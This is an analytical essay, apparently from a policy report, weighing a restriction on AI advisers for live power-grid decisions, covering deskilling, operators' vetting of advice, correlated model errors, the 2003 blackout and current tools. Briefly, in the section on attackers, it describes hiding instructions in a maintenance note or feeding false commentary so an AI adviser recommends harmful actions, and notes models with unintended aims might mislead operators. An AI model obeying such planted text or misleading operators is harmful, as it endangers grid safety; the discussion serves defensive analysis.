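All of these remedies depend on operators knowing the grid well enough to use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation tends to erode that knowledge. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Supervision takes much the same skill as the task itself, and people keep it only by practising. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack this experience.

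The paper also describes a problem that practice can't solve. If a computer is used to make a decision because it can weigh more factors more quickly than a person can, the person can't check in real time that the decision is correct and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

With an AI adviser, operators still carry out the switching, so they keep that part of the skill, but they stop working out the remedy themselves. An operator who hasn't worked out a switching plan in a year may have trouble telling a sound plan from one that only looks sound, and will also do worse at making their own plan after rejecting bad advice. In the formula, skill loss raises both the miss rate and the unaided error rate.

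Bainbridge proposed letting operators work by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, training them regularly on a simulator. If an adviser lowers the error rate from 3% to 1.3%, making a tenth of decisions without it would raise the average to about 1.5%. Simulator practice avoids that risk but takes people off shift. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

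### Evidence on loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the video image, and the doctors used it for some examinations. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

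That is a drop of about a fifth among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that it was not fully clear how patients were selected, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference should have raised the rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or other trends could explain some of the drop.

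According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and colleagues said the decline was greater in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, but the difference could also be due to chance, since unusually high figures tend to fall when measured again.

A newer trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from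 its rate before.

The two results are compatible. Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors after they no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations, so the Polish doctors' decline may be a temporary habit of looking less carefully. An operator whose adviser fails during a storm is in a similar position, working without an AI they normally use. A temporary habit is easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the operator would have only minutes to do so.

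People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group scored 50% on a quiz about the work, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the part of the job closest to vetting. There is some evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures, though the study included only six doctors.

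The longest exposure was among accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to the same article. None of these studies tested control-room operators, and three months of colonoscopy data can't show much about what happens over a ten-year career. Still, the studies suggest that a utility should regularly measure how well operators perform without the AI adviser, rather than assume they perform as well as they did before they began using it.

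### Which advice people can vet reliably

Vetting can probably be made reliable for some kinds of advice. The best candidates are recommendations whose effects can be calculated from independently confirmed data, with time to spare before a decision is due. Switching plans for later the same day fit this description. Koster and colleagues found that operators' decisions depend on both time and uncertainty. A plan for tomorrow leaves plenty of time but relies on uncertain weather forecasts, while in real time the problem is clear but there is little time to act. Planning a few hours ahead falls between the two, and GridOptions already works on that timescale.

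A four-minute switching recommendation could qualify too, if the simulation runs automatically and the control room has enough meters and people to check the simulation's inputs. The safeguard would then depend little on the operator's own judgement. A utility that relied on an explanation and an "accept" button would have little reason to expect a miss rate much below 50%.

People may never be able to vet some advice reliably. Operators still can't vet an alarm that a summary leaves out. Advice to wait ten minutes for a repair crew before cutting off customers depends on judgements about the crew and the weather that no power-flow model contains. In those cases, vetting is only as reliable as the operator, and none of the tested remedies has made people dependable at catching wrong advice once they have seen it.

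Vetting that depends on judgement will probably get harder as advisers become more capable. Their mistakes will be rarer and more plausible, and their plans may combine actions that no operator has tried. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Operators will also have less practice at finding remedies themselves.

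An adviser's capability matters much less when its advice is tested in simulation, because a brilliant switching plan takes about as long to simulate as a clumsy one. A more capable adviser could even help by checking the outage log first and listing the readings that would prove it wrong. But it would still be misled by a stuck meter it couldn't detect, and after years of good advice the operator would have less reason to phone and check.

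## What is the case for restricting now?

An adviser that is rarely wrong can reduce errors even when people can't vet its advice reliably, so poor vetting alone doesn't justify a restriction. Supporters also need a reason to think either that average error rates understate the danger or that the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks. They can point to false assurance, errors that many utilities make at once, attackers, and the difficulty of reversing adoption.

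Hardly anyone has called for exactly this restriction. The closest official statement is the security agencies' warning against using language models for safety decisions. Among researchers, Ben Green of the University of Michigan comes closest. Most of the other authors discussed here recommend something milder, though their findings support a restriction.

### False assurance and misplaced blame

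Owners and regulators tend to accept an AI adviser because they expect a person to catch its mistakes. If people can't do that, the owner faces more risk than it realises and may neglect other protection. After an accident, the operator who accepted the advice takes the blame, so the vendor and the owner have less reason to fix the design. An owner should therefore show that this human check works before relying on it.

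Green (2021) makes this argument about courts, police forces and welfare offices in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress the official's freedom to depart from its advice, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. None required anyone to test how people perform with the algorithm before it went into use. Yet Green reads the great majority of research as suggesting that people can't reliably do what these policies require.

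Human oversight also lets vendors and agencies promote an algorithm as better than human judgement, then point to the human overseer when asked about its errors. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the companies behind the system blamed its users, although the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%.

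Green wants agencies to publish a written case for any algorithm they plan to use in high-stakes decisions. The case would include experiments, ideally with laypeople first and then with the officials who would use the algorithm, to show that people can oversee it and that they decide better with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green argues that everyone should presume the oversight does not work until the agency produces this evidence. Green rejects both a general ban on algorithms and their unsupervised use.

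In a control room, that would come very close to the proposed restriction. But Green would also let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little human discretion, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Relieving an overloaded line may be such a decision, because the physics doesn't depend on who is on shift, but choosing which customers to cut off is not. A utility with an excellent AI adviser could therefore cite Green to support automatic control.

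*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology's reputation as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of its main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. It later emerged that managers had known about a recurring blockage for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

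Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the harm came to light slowly, after inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. A blackout, by contrast, is public within seconds. The log would record who accepted the busbar recommendation and when, while investigators might need months to find an outdated network model. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and suggests rethinking how regulators certify such systems but does not call for a restriction.

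An opponent can accept all of this and still think withholding the advice is the wrong remedy. If operators make 13 errors in 1,000 decisions with an adviser and 30 without one, a restriction would more than double the errors to correct a false belief. It would be simpler to admit that the human check is weak and make the owner and vendor liable for bad advice.

Supporters can reply that a utility needs evidence before it can say this, and that utilities now usually promise a human check instead of providing that evidence. This is a good reply, but it supports requiring evidence of the control room's overall results, which a utility could provide even if its operators missed half of the adviser's mistakes.

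### The same wrong answer in many control rooms

When one control room makes a mistake, neighbouring utilities can often help by sending power or changing their own flows. If many utilities use the same AI model, or models that make similar errors, the neighbours may make mistakes in the same hour. Failures in infrastructure also spread, so ten errors on one evening do more damage than ten on separate days. Because a trial in one control room can't detect this danger, supporters of restriction argue that utilities should not adopt AI advisers widely until operators can stop the shared errors.

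Suppose ten neighbouring control rooms, each with an AI adviser, face similar decisions in a storm. Each adviser is wrong 2% of the time and operators miss half of its mistakes, so each room accepts bad advice in 1% of storms. If the advisers err independently, three or more rooms will accept bad advice together in about one storm in 8,800. If the advisers always err together, that happens in about one storm in 53. The average number of errors and each room's own record would be the same in both cases.

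Better vetting would make it much rarer for several control rooms to go wrong together. If operators missed only 5% of wrong recommendations, three or more rooms would go wrong together in about one storm in 4,300, even if their advisers always erred together. This assumes that operators in different rooms judge independently, but a plausible explanation that fools one of them could easily fool the rest.

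Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

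How much of this agreement is suspicious depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. The cause matters less to a utility, because in a storm that is hard for every adviser, they would all still give bad advice at once. A more important limitation is that these tests put general questions to language models, and optimisers that run on each utility's own network data might err quite differently.

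Failures in critical infrastructure can spread from one system to another. García Rábade (2026) recalls in *A de apagón* that the April 2025 blackout left Spain without electricity or communications. Losing communications would also make advice harder to vet, since operators might be unable to phone the substation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends this concern across sectors, because a fault in one widely used model could affect every application built on it.

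There is one attempt to model the spread of AI through a power grid, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It simulated companies that generate power and companies that supply it to consumers, which took turns changing their output or load. Companies with AI could consider every possible change, while those without it considered only small ones. With a few AI users, the system moved towards the best overall result. As the number of AI users grew, more of the 50 simulated runs fell into a much worse state and tended to stay there.

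The harm came when a company with AI occasionally made a bad move too big for the next company to make up for. Companies limited to small steps made only small mistakes. Tapia and colleagues also modelled AI that made decisions faster, kept communications running or picked the best option more consistently, and none of these did similar harm.

The paper is exploratory. It has had no formal peer review, it uses a single algorithm, and its attempt to reproduce the published model it started from only partly succeeded. The simulation includes no overloaded lines or cascading failures. Its companies move one at a time, so it doesn't test what happens when all of them receive the same wrong answer together. At most, the paper is a reason to be careful with tools that propose large and unusual moves. Tapia and colleagues recommend either human oversight, which is the safeguard in doubt here, or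 keeping AI in non-critical positions.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the best reasons not to worry about shared models. Writing mainly about hiring, they argue that a fault may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses one algorithm. On the grid, one incident could lead to a correction for every utility with the same adviser. They add that a vendor could combine several algorithms into one that performs at least as well as the separate ones, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

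Part of their reassurance doesn't carry over. In hiring, the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without work but not how many. Nothing fixes the number of blackouts. Combining models may also gain less than they hope. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If σ² is the variance of this part for a single model and ρ the average correlation between models, the variance of the average over *N* models is:

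(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. In the data, the second term was about half the variance of a single model.

A regulator could instead limit how many neighbouring utilities rely on one model, or supervise the company that provides it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) discusses a British regime for overseeing suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and expects it to cover major AI providers. Either measure would address shared errors more directly than testing operators would. But vetting can also stop a shared error whose cause nobody has discovered yet.

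### Errors that an attacker chooses

A trial measures how often an AI adviser gives bad advice by accident. An attacker who can alter its data or instructions could make it give bad advice that looks sensible, when a mistake would do the most damage. If operators accept about half of such advice, the error rate from the trial is a poor guide to the danger. Utilities should therefore wait to use AI advisers until operators can recognise bad advice of this kind.

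CSET warns that AI brings infrastructure companies new cyber threats as well as better defences. An attacker might feed the adviser false measurements, such as a reading of 200 megawatts on a line that carries 560. If the adviser is a language model, the attacker might hide instructions in text it reads, such as a maintenance note with an instruction to treat a certain breaker as available. Even without an attacker, a model might mislead operators if training had given it aims its developers did not intend.

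There seems to be no public record of such an attack on an adviser to grid operators, and the nearest evidence comes from simulated financial markets. Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true value more closely when language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Then, while still displaying the correct value, they gave every model the same false commentary, which said that the value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that in the random traders' market. Only 42% to 68% of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

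The models in that experiment traded directly, so the experiment shows how easily false information can turn good advice into bad, but it doesn't test whether a person would catch the bad advice. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens outside finance, and they don't propose a restriction.

The combined error formula shows why vetting matters so much in an attack. If the adviser is certain to be wrong, *p* is 1 and the error rate becomes *m* + (1 − *m*)*h*. With a miss rate *m* of 50% and an unaided error rate *h* of 3%, operators get 51.5% of those decisions wrong, regardless of how accurate the adviser is at other times.

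If all errors did equal harm, attacks would still have to affect about one decision in 30 to outweigh the benefits of the adviser that is normally wrong 2% of the time. If each malicious recommendation that an operator accepted did a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, one in 3,000 would be enough, or one attack in about 17 years for an operator who receives 180 consequential recommendations a year. Nobody knows the true rate, and attackers may well wait until many utilities use an adviser before targeting it.

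But attackers can already mislead operators without AI. A falsified meter reading also corrupts the operator's own simulation, so withholding the adviser would leave that weakness in place. Delay could also hold back defences. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, describes attackers who already use AI to target industrial controllers, and recommends that policymakers make it easier to use AI defences in operational technology.

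The objection about defences is weak against a narrow rule, since software that looks for intruders does not advise anyone on switching. The point about falsified meters is harder to answer. A corrupted adviser supplies a harmful action and a reason for it, whereas a false reading leaves the operator to work out what to do. But the protection against both is information from a source the attacker hasn't reached.

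### Choices that are hard to undo

A utility can switch off a new AI adviser in an afternoon. Ten years later, switching it off may be much harder because the utility has fewer operators, less practice at working by hand, and procedures that assume the adviser is there. If adoption is hard to reverse and better evidence is coming, a utility can gain by waiting for that evidence, even when the adviser looks worthwhile today.

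*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper expects AI to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in, and warns that reversing course could become "prohibitively costly". But it calls for safeguards that make infrastructure more resilient while AI spreads, and describes the current momentum as strong enough to withstand them. It supports the premise about reversibility but does not call for a restriction.

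In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Using the development of wild land as their example, they showed that a positive expected benefit is not enough to justify acting now when the choice can't be undone and information will arrive later. This holds even for someone with no particular dislike of risk, because acting now gives up the chance to use that information.

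Suppose an AI adviser to a control room has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it prevents 10 units of damage a year, and a 40% chance of being bad, in which case it causes 12. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 units a year, so adoption looks worthwhile. Now suppose the decision covers two years, and a trial in the first year may reveal whether the adviser is good or bad.

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
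|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Wait, and learn the answer | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adopt now, learn the answer, and remove a bad adviser at no cost | 1.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A utility that waits and learns whether the adviser is good adopts only a good one, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 units in the second year, compared with 2.4 units from adopting irreversibly. If adoption is irreversible, waiting is better as long as the trial has more than a one-in-four chance of showing whether the adviser is good.

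The argument for waiting fails if waiting yields no information, because the utility then faces the same choice a year later and has lost a year of the adviser's benefits. This could easily happen under a badly designed restriction. The proposal allows simulator trials, but a vendor that can't sell its product may not pay for them. Rare errors and model updates can also leave a trial inconclusive.

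The case for waiting also fails when adoption is easy to reverse. A utility that can remove a bad adviser at no cost does best by adopting now and running the trial at the same time. In the example, waiting is better only if removal would cost more than 3 units, a quarter of what a bad adviser costs in a year. Most utilities are probably below that threshold for the first year or two, since they still have their old tools and their operators remember how to use them. The cost of removal rises with time, so a utility could protect itself by keeping those tools and skills instead of delaying adoption.

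Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths in a blackout that an adviser would have prevented. Mussington (2026), in *The Harness Gap*, observes that governing a powerful technology under uncertainty always involves a bet, and a restriction is a bet that the losses from waiting will be smaller than the harm it prevents. By contrast, *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats AI as a way to cut costs and improve reliability, with risks to manage along the way.

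The value-of-waiting argument therefore supports a temporary restriction tied to funded trials with a deadline for results, but not a restriction with no plan for producing evidence.

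## What would a delay cost?

A restriction would leave operators with the tools, colleagues and habits they have now, so harm that an AI adviser would have prevented would still happen. The best-documented case of such harm is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario.

### An afternoon without alarms

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs events in two control rooms. One belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron in Ohio, and the other to MISO, which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's part of the grid.

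MISO was the first to lose its overview of the grid. At 12:15 its state estimator, which compares measurements with a network model, stopped giving usable results because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model by 13:00 but forgot to turn the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because a second line had tripped at 14:02 and the model still included it. An engineer suspected this, but a MISO operator said, wrongly, that the line was in service. Twenty minutes passed before anyone phoned PJM to check. The estimator was back to normal at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

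FirstEnergy's trouble began at 13:31, when a 597-megawatt generating unit shut down. Its operators did not study what the next failure would do, and the company did not routinely run such studies. At 14:14 the alarm software stalled. The screens did not show this, so operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The server running the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the control room, and the alarms stayed frozen.

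Three 345-kilovolt lines then touched overgrown trees and tripped, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three were within their emergency ratings, and the first was at only 44%. The neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 and 15:19 about a line that had briefly tripped, and FirstEnergy's operator replied that without an alarm they saw no problem. The Perry nuclear plant also reported voltage spikes. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

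At 16:05:57 an overloaded line called Sammis-Star tripped, and the failure spread beyond Ohio. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand (about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load) around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the blackout. The operators had the authority to do it, but for most of the afternoon they did not know there was an emergency.

### What an adviser could have changed

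Whether an AI adviser would have helped depends mainly on which data it used. FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped, but its system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP.

| Moment | Data an adviser might have used | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14, alarms stall | FirstEnergy's alarm log | No warning, because an empty log looks like a quiet grid |
| 14:14, alarms stall | FirstEnergy's live measurements, still valid | A warning that readings were changing but no alarms were arriving |
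| 15:05, first line trips | Breaker readings at FirstEnergy or MISO, both correct | A warning that the line was out and that losing another could overload the rest |
| 15:05, first line trips | The outage list behind MISO's monitoring tool, which still showed the line in service | False reassurance |
| 15:35, AEP and PJM seek a remedy | Their own picture of the grid, which included a line already lost | Cuts to power trades, which would barely have helped |
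| 15:32 and 15:41, more lines trip | Line ratings, with no information about trees | Continued reliance on lines that were about to fail |

An adviser could have helped most at MISO just after 15:05. MISO had received the breaker alarms for the lost line, but its operators had to look up which line a breaker belonged to, and often also whether that line affected a part of the grid they monitored. An AI that summarises alarms could have done this for them. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the earliest possible warning would have come at 15:10 if MISO's monitoring tool had received current outage data, leaving almost an hour to act.

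None of this required AI, though. NERC concluded that contingency analysis, an ordinary program that simulates each possible next failure, would have alerted FirstEnergy if it had run every 5 to 15 minutes. A simple check that the alarm software was working would also have helped. Delaying AI therefore means forgoing what it would add to well-maintained conventional software, which FirstEnergy did not have in 2003.

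Operators might also have ignored good advice from an AI, just as they dismissed AEP's correct information because their own screens showed no trouble. NERC thought they would have been more receptive had they known that their alarms had failed, so telling them about the failure may have been the most useful advice. FirstEnergy could also disconnect few customers by remote control, so staff might not have had time to carry out a recommendation at 15:45 to cut 1,500 megawatts.

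### How operators manage now

Control rooms have better tools today, but operators still work with data that disagree. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes two half-shifts observing eight operators at TenneT, the Dutch grid company. In one incident, loading on part of the grid rose to 110% although the forecast showed no congestion. When it reached 120%, the senior operator simulated two switching plans, but neither solved the problem. Paying power producers to change their output would have taken too long, so the operator first isolated a section of the grid. This ended the overload but left the area unable to withstand another failure. The operator then arranged for producers to change their output.

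The cause was a plant that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 megawatts. An AI adviser might have found a switching plan that kept the safety margin, but TenneT's GridOptions works from the same forecasts and would probably have started with the same wrong figure.

These forecasts ran only every one to three hours, and operators compared them by hand with live readings spread over six screens at each desk and a shared wall of displays. Koster also reports that operators sometimes knowingly let loading reach 120% of the level at which the grid could survive another failure. Running the grid without AI advice therefore already involves some accepted risk.

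That risk is hard to quantify. There seems to be no published figure for how often grid operators choose the wrong remedy, so the 3% unaided error rate in earlier examples is an assumption. Alarm load is also poorly documented. NERC notes that FirstEnergy would have expected "scores" of routine alarms in 90 minutes on a typical day, or roughly one every minute or two. A storm would presumably bring many more.

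There is more evidence that the job is getting harder. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 top-level energy emergency alerts in North America in 2023, up from 6 in 2017. However, these alerts signal power shortages, which better switching can do little about. Congestion is closer to the problem an adviser would address, and in the Netherlands it has led TenneT to refuse new connections and postpone maintenance. Extra staff would help, but they take time to train. Koster found that TenneT teaches its operators internally because no outside course covers the work.

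### What is in use or on trial

GridOptions recommends ways to reconnect lines inside substations so that less power flows over congested ones. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version that covered nine substations and planned each day's switching the evening before. TenneT's usual simulator tested every plan, including how it would hold up under further failures, and the operator chose among them. Because operators need time to understand an unfamiliar plan, TenneT gave them a fixed shortlist, to be revised perhaps once a month.

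Simple switching plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching. The developers also found a significant improvement over the plans operators usually consider, but they don't give its size, which is needed to estimate what would be lost through a delay.

TenneT has tested whether operators can use the tool, but not whether they can vet its advice. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) gave set tasks to all eight senior operators who used the tool. The operators scored 90 out of 100 on average, and nobody failed a task outright. Three of them rated the workload and found it minimal. The developers acknowledge that the test included no poor advice. It also did not compare using the tool with working unaided.

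It is also debatable whether this version of GridOptions is AI. It calculates power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations, then uses a standard shortest-path algorithm to find good sequences. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues mention machine learning only as a way to speed up later versions. If a restriction covered only machine learning, TenneT could keep using this version and would lose only what learned models would have added during the delay.

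The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States, uses language models to help review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro, a senior vice-president of OATI, the vendor that built the tool, describes its use in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. About 700 new requests arrive each day, and staff spend around 40 hours reviewing the outages for a single day. Each night, the tool analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies, and human reviewers make the decisions.

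Those eight minutes are computer time. Khuhro does not report how many of the 40 hours the tool saves, how many problems it misses or how many of its flags are wrong. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the ISO had written in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the expected benefits depended on the prototype meeting its performance targets. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators tested the pilot's four agents one at a time because AI systems can produce false statements. At an industry panel that Khuhro describes, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the model with conventional methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence, which assumes that they can catch what the model misses.

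EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, has developed aLLarMa, which lets operators ask questions about alarms and network data in plain English. The answer appears as a table with an explanation by a language model, so the operator can check one against the other. In slides from March, EPRI (2026) claims that the tool speeds up decisions and that its design eliminates hallucinations, but gives no measurements for either. A new feature suggests basic actions, which could bring the tool within the restriction if operators used the feature for live decisions.

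The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's eGridGPT was still a concept in the 2024 report by Choi and colleagues. A language model would propose actions, a simulated copy of the grid would test them, and the operator would choose among those that passed. The only reported result is for a clerical task: a small language model took minutes to match equipment names between two models of the same grid, which usually takes staff weeks. Language models have improved greatly since then, but this result would be weak evidence about emergency advice from any model. A follow-up, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), calls rigorous testing, validation and human oversight crucial.

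The most specific figure for a safety benefit is a vendor's claim about forecasting. N-SIDE's *Enhancing TSO's grid security with probabilistic forecasting* claims that its method missed 63% fewer cases of congestion on TenneT's grid over six months than a conventional forecast did, at a setting where 60% of the warnings were correct. Tools that choose how to relieve congestion are less advanced. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, found that switching plans could reduce the need to pay power stations to change their output, but operators would still have to verify the plans extensively. A review by NESO, Britain's grid operator, found only a handful of grid companies in the early stages of using machine learning for such plans.

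The proposed restriction would allow next-day planning, outage paperwork and most forecasting, which account for nearly all the benefits reported so far. It would forbid help with consequential live decisions, for which none of these sources reports a measured benefit.

### Learning from live use

Opponents of delay argue that operators learn to vet advice through practice, and that vendors discover their product's mistakes when people use it. Khuhro reports a similar lesson from California, where the first 80% of developing a model was easy and the last 20% was the hard part, which involved daily feedback from users.

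FirstEnergy shows the limits of learning on the job. Its operators had plenty of experience with normal operations, but they had no simulator training for emergencies and had never faced a major disturbance. An operator who receives three or four wrong recommendations a year will also learn little from them, especially if nobody points them out. A simulator can present that many wrong recommendations in a morning, and shadow operation can collect the adviser's real mistakes without putting the grid at risk.

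A delay would still mean losing some evidence, since operators may behave differently when a real city depends on their decision, and only live use can show how. That is a good reason to run a limited live trial once simulator results are satisfactory, but a weak reason to adopt AI advisers generally before anyone has run the simulations.

### Chatbots on a private phone

If a utility cannot offer an approved adviser, its operators might turn to a public chatbot. That would be worse because the chatbot would have no live grid data or simulator, investigators would have no log of its advice, and operators might reveal confidential details of the network to it.

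AI advisers are understandably tempting to operators, who may need to find a rule in minutes. Choi and colleagues put NERC's reliability standards alone at 1,926 pages. Outside tools also enter control rooms easily when they are useful. For example, Koster saw a public weather site on TenneT's shared display wall.

There seem to be no figures on how often control-room staff use unapproved chatbots. An operator with four minutes to relieve an overloaded power line is unlikely to spend them typing a description of the grid into a phone. Staff are more likely to use unapproved chatbots to look up procedures, draft reports and plan, and the restriction would let a utility provide an approved tool for these tasks. But a cautious utility might treat a narrow restriction as a reason to provide no tool at all.

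### Attackers will not wait

Attackers can use AI without a regulator's approval. Defenders would keep their intrusion detection under the restriction, but detection and operating advice can overlap during an attack.

Suppose security software finds an intruder in a substation's control network and recommends cutting the substation off from remote control. Operators would then have to send a crew to switch equipment there. This is a consequential live decision, so the restriction would apply. Waiting for a specialist might give the intruder time to open breakers, but acting on a false alarm would take remote control away from the operators, which is part of what an attacker would try to do. A small water utility with no security specialist on the night shift would probably lose the most from a delay.

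This is the best argument for an exception, perhaps one for isolation steps that the utility has already studied and can quickly reverse. It does not justify an exception for ordinary switching advice. Some useful defences would not need an exception. For example, an attacker might try to freeze the alarms while the grid keeps running, as happened by accident at FirstEnergy. A program that compares live readings with the alarm log could expose this without recommending any action on the grid.

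Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much AI advice helps operators during an attack on a control room, so neither side can say how large the loss from a delay would be.

### Is the standard stricter for AI than for everything else?

Utilities have long used ordinary software without proving that operators can catch its mistakes. In August 2003, for example, MISO considered its state estimator still under development. Its monitoring tool gave wrong results after 15:05 because it relied on an outage list that nobody was required to update in real time. Operators also act on what other people tell them, such as the MISO colleague who wrongly said a line was in service. It seems inconsistent to require such proof only for AI.

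Supporters of a restriction can answer that ordinary software fails in more familiar ways. MISO's state estimator at least signalled that its results did not fit the measurements, whereas a language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones. But MISO's monitoring tool gave no such signal, so the difference is one of degree.

Unlike an AI adviser, human colleagues also share responsibility for the outcome, and one person's mistake isn't repeated in dozens of control rooms on the same evening. North American operators must pass a certification exam, though the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that certification gave little insight into how they would handle emergencies.

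The proposal is harder to defend when advice is compared with direct control. Swissgrid (2026), which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, uses an AI tool to automatically activate control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. Operators regularly check the results. A rule limited to advice would not cover this tool, but it would block one whose recommendations an operator could refuse. Automatic balancing is a narrow, repetitive task that may well deserve different treatment, but regulators should have to justify that on safety grounds.

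The objection succeeds against a rule that applies only to software labelled "AI". A fairer rule would cover any software that recommends consequential actions on live systems, but it could force utilities to switch off programs they have relied on for decades, which might be more dangerous than leaving them untested. A regulator could reasonably test new tools before use and old ones while they remain in service. That would still be a double standard, but it would be based on the danger of removing a tool rather than on how the tool works.

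### How better advisers would change the balance

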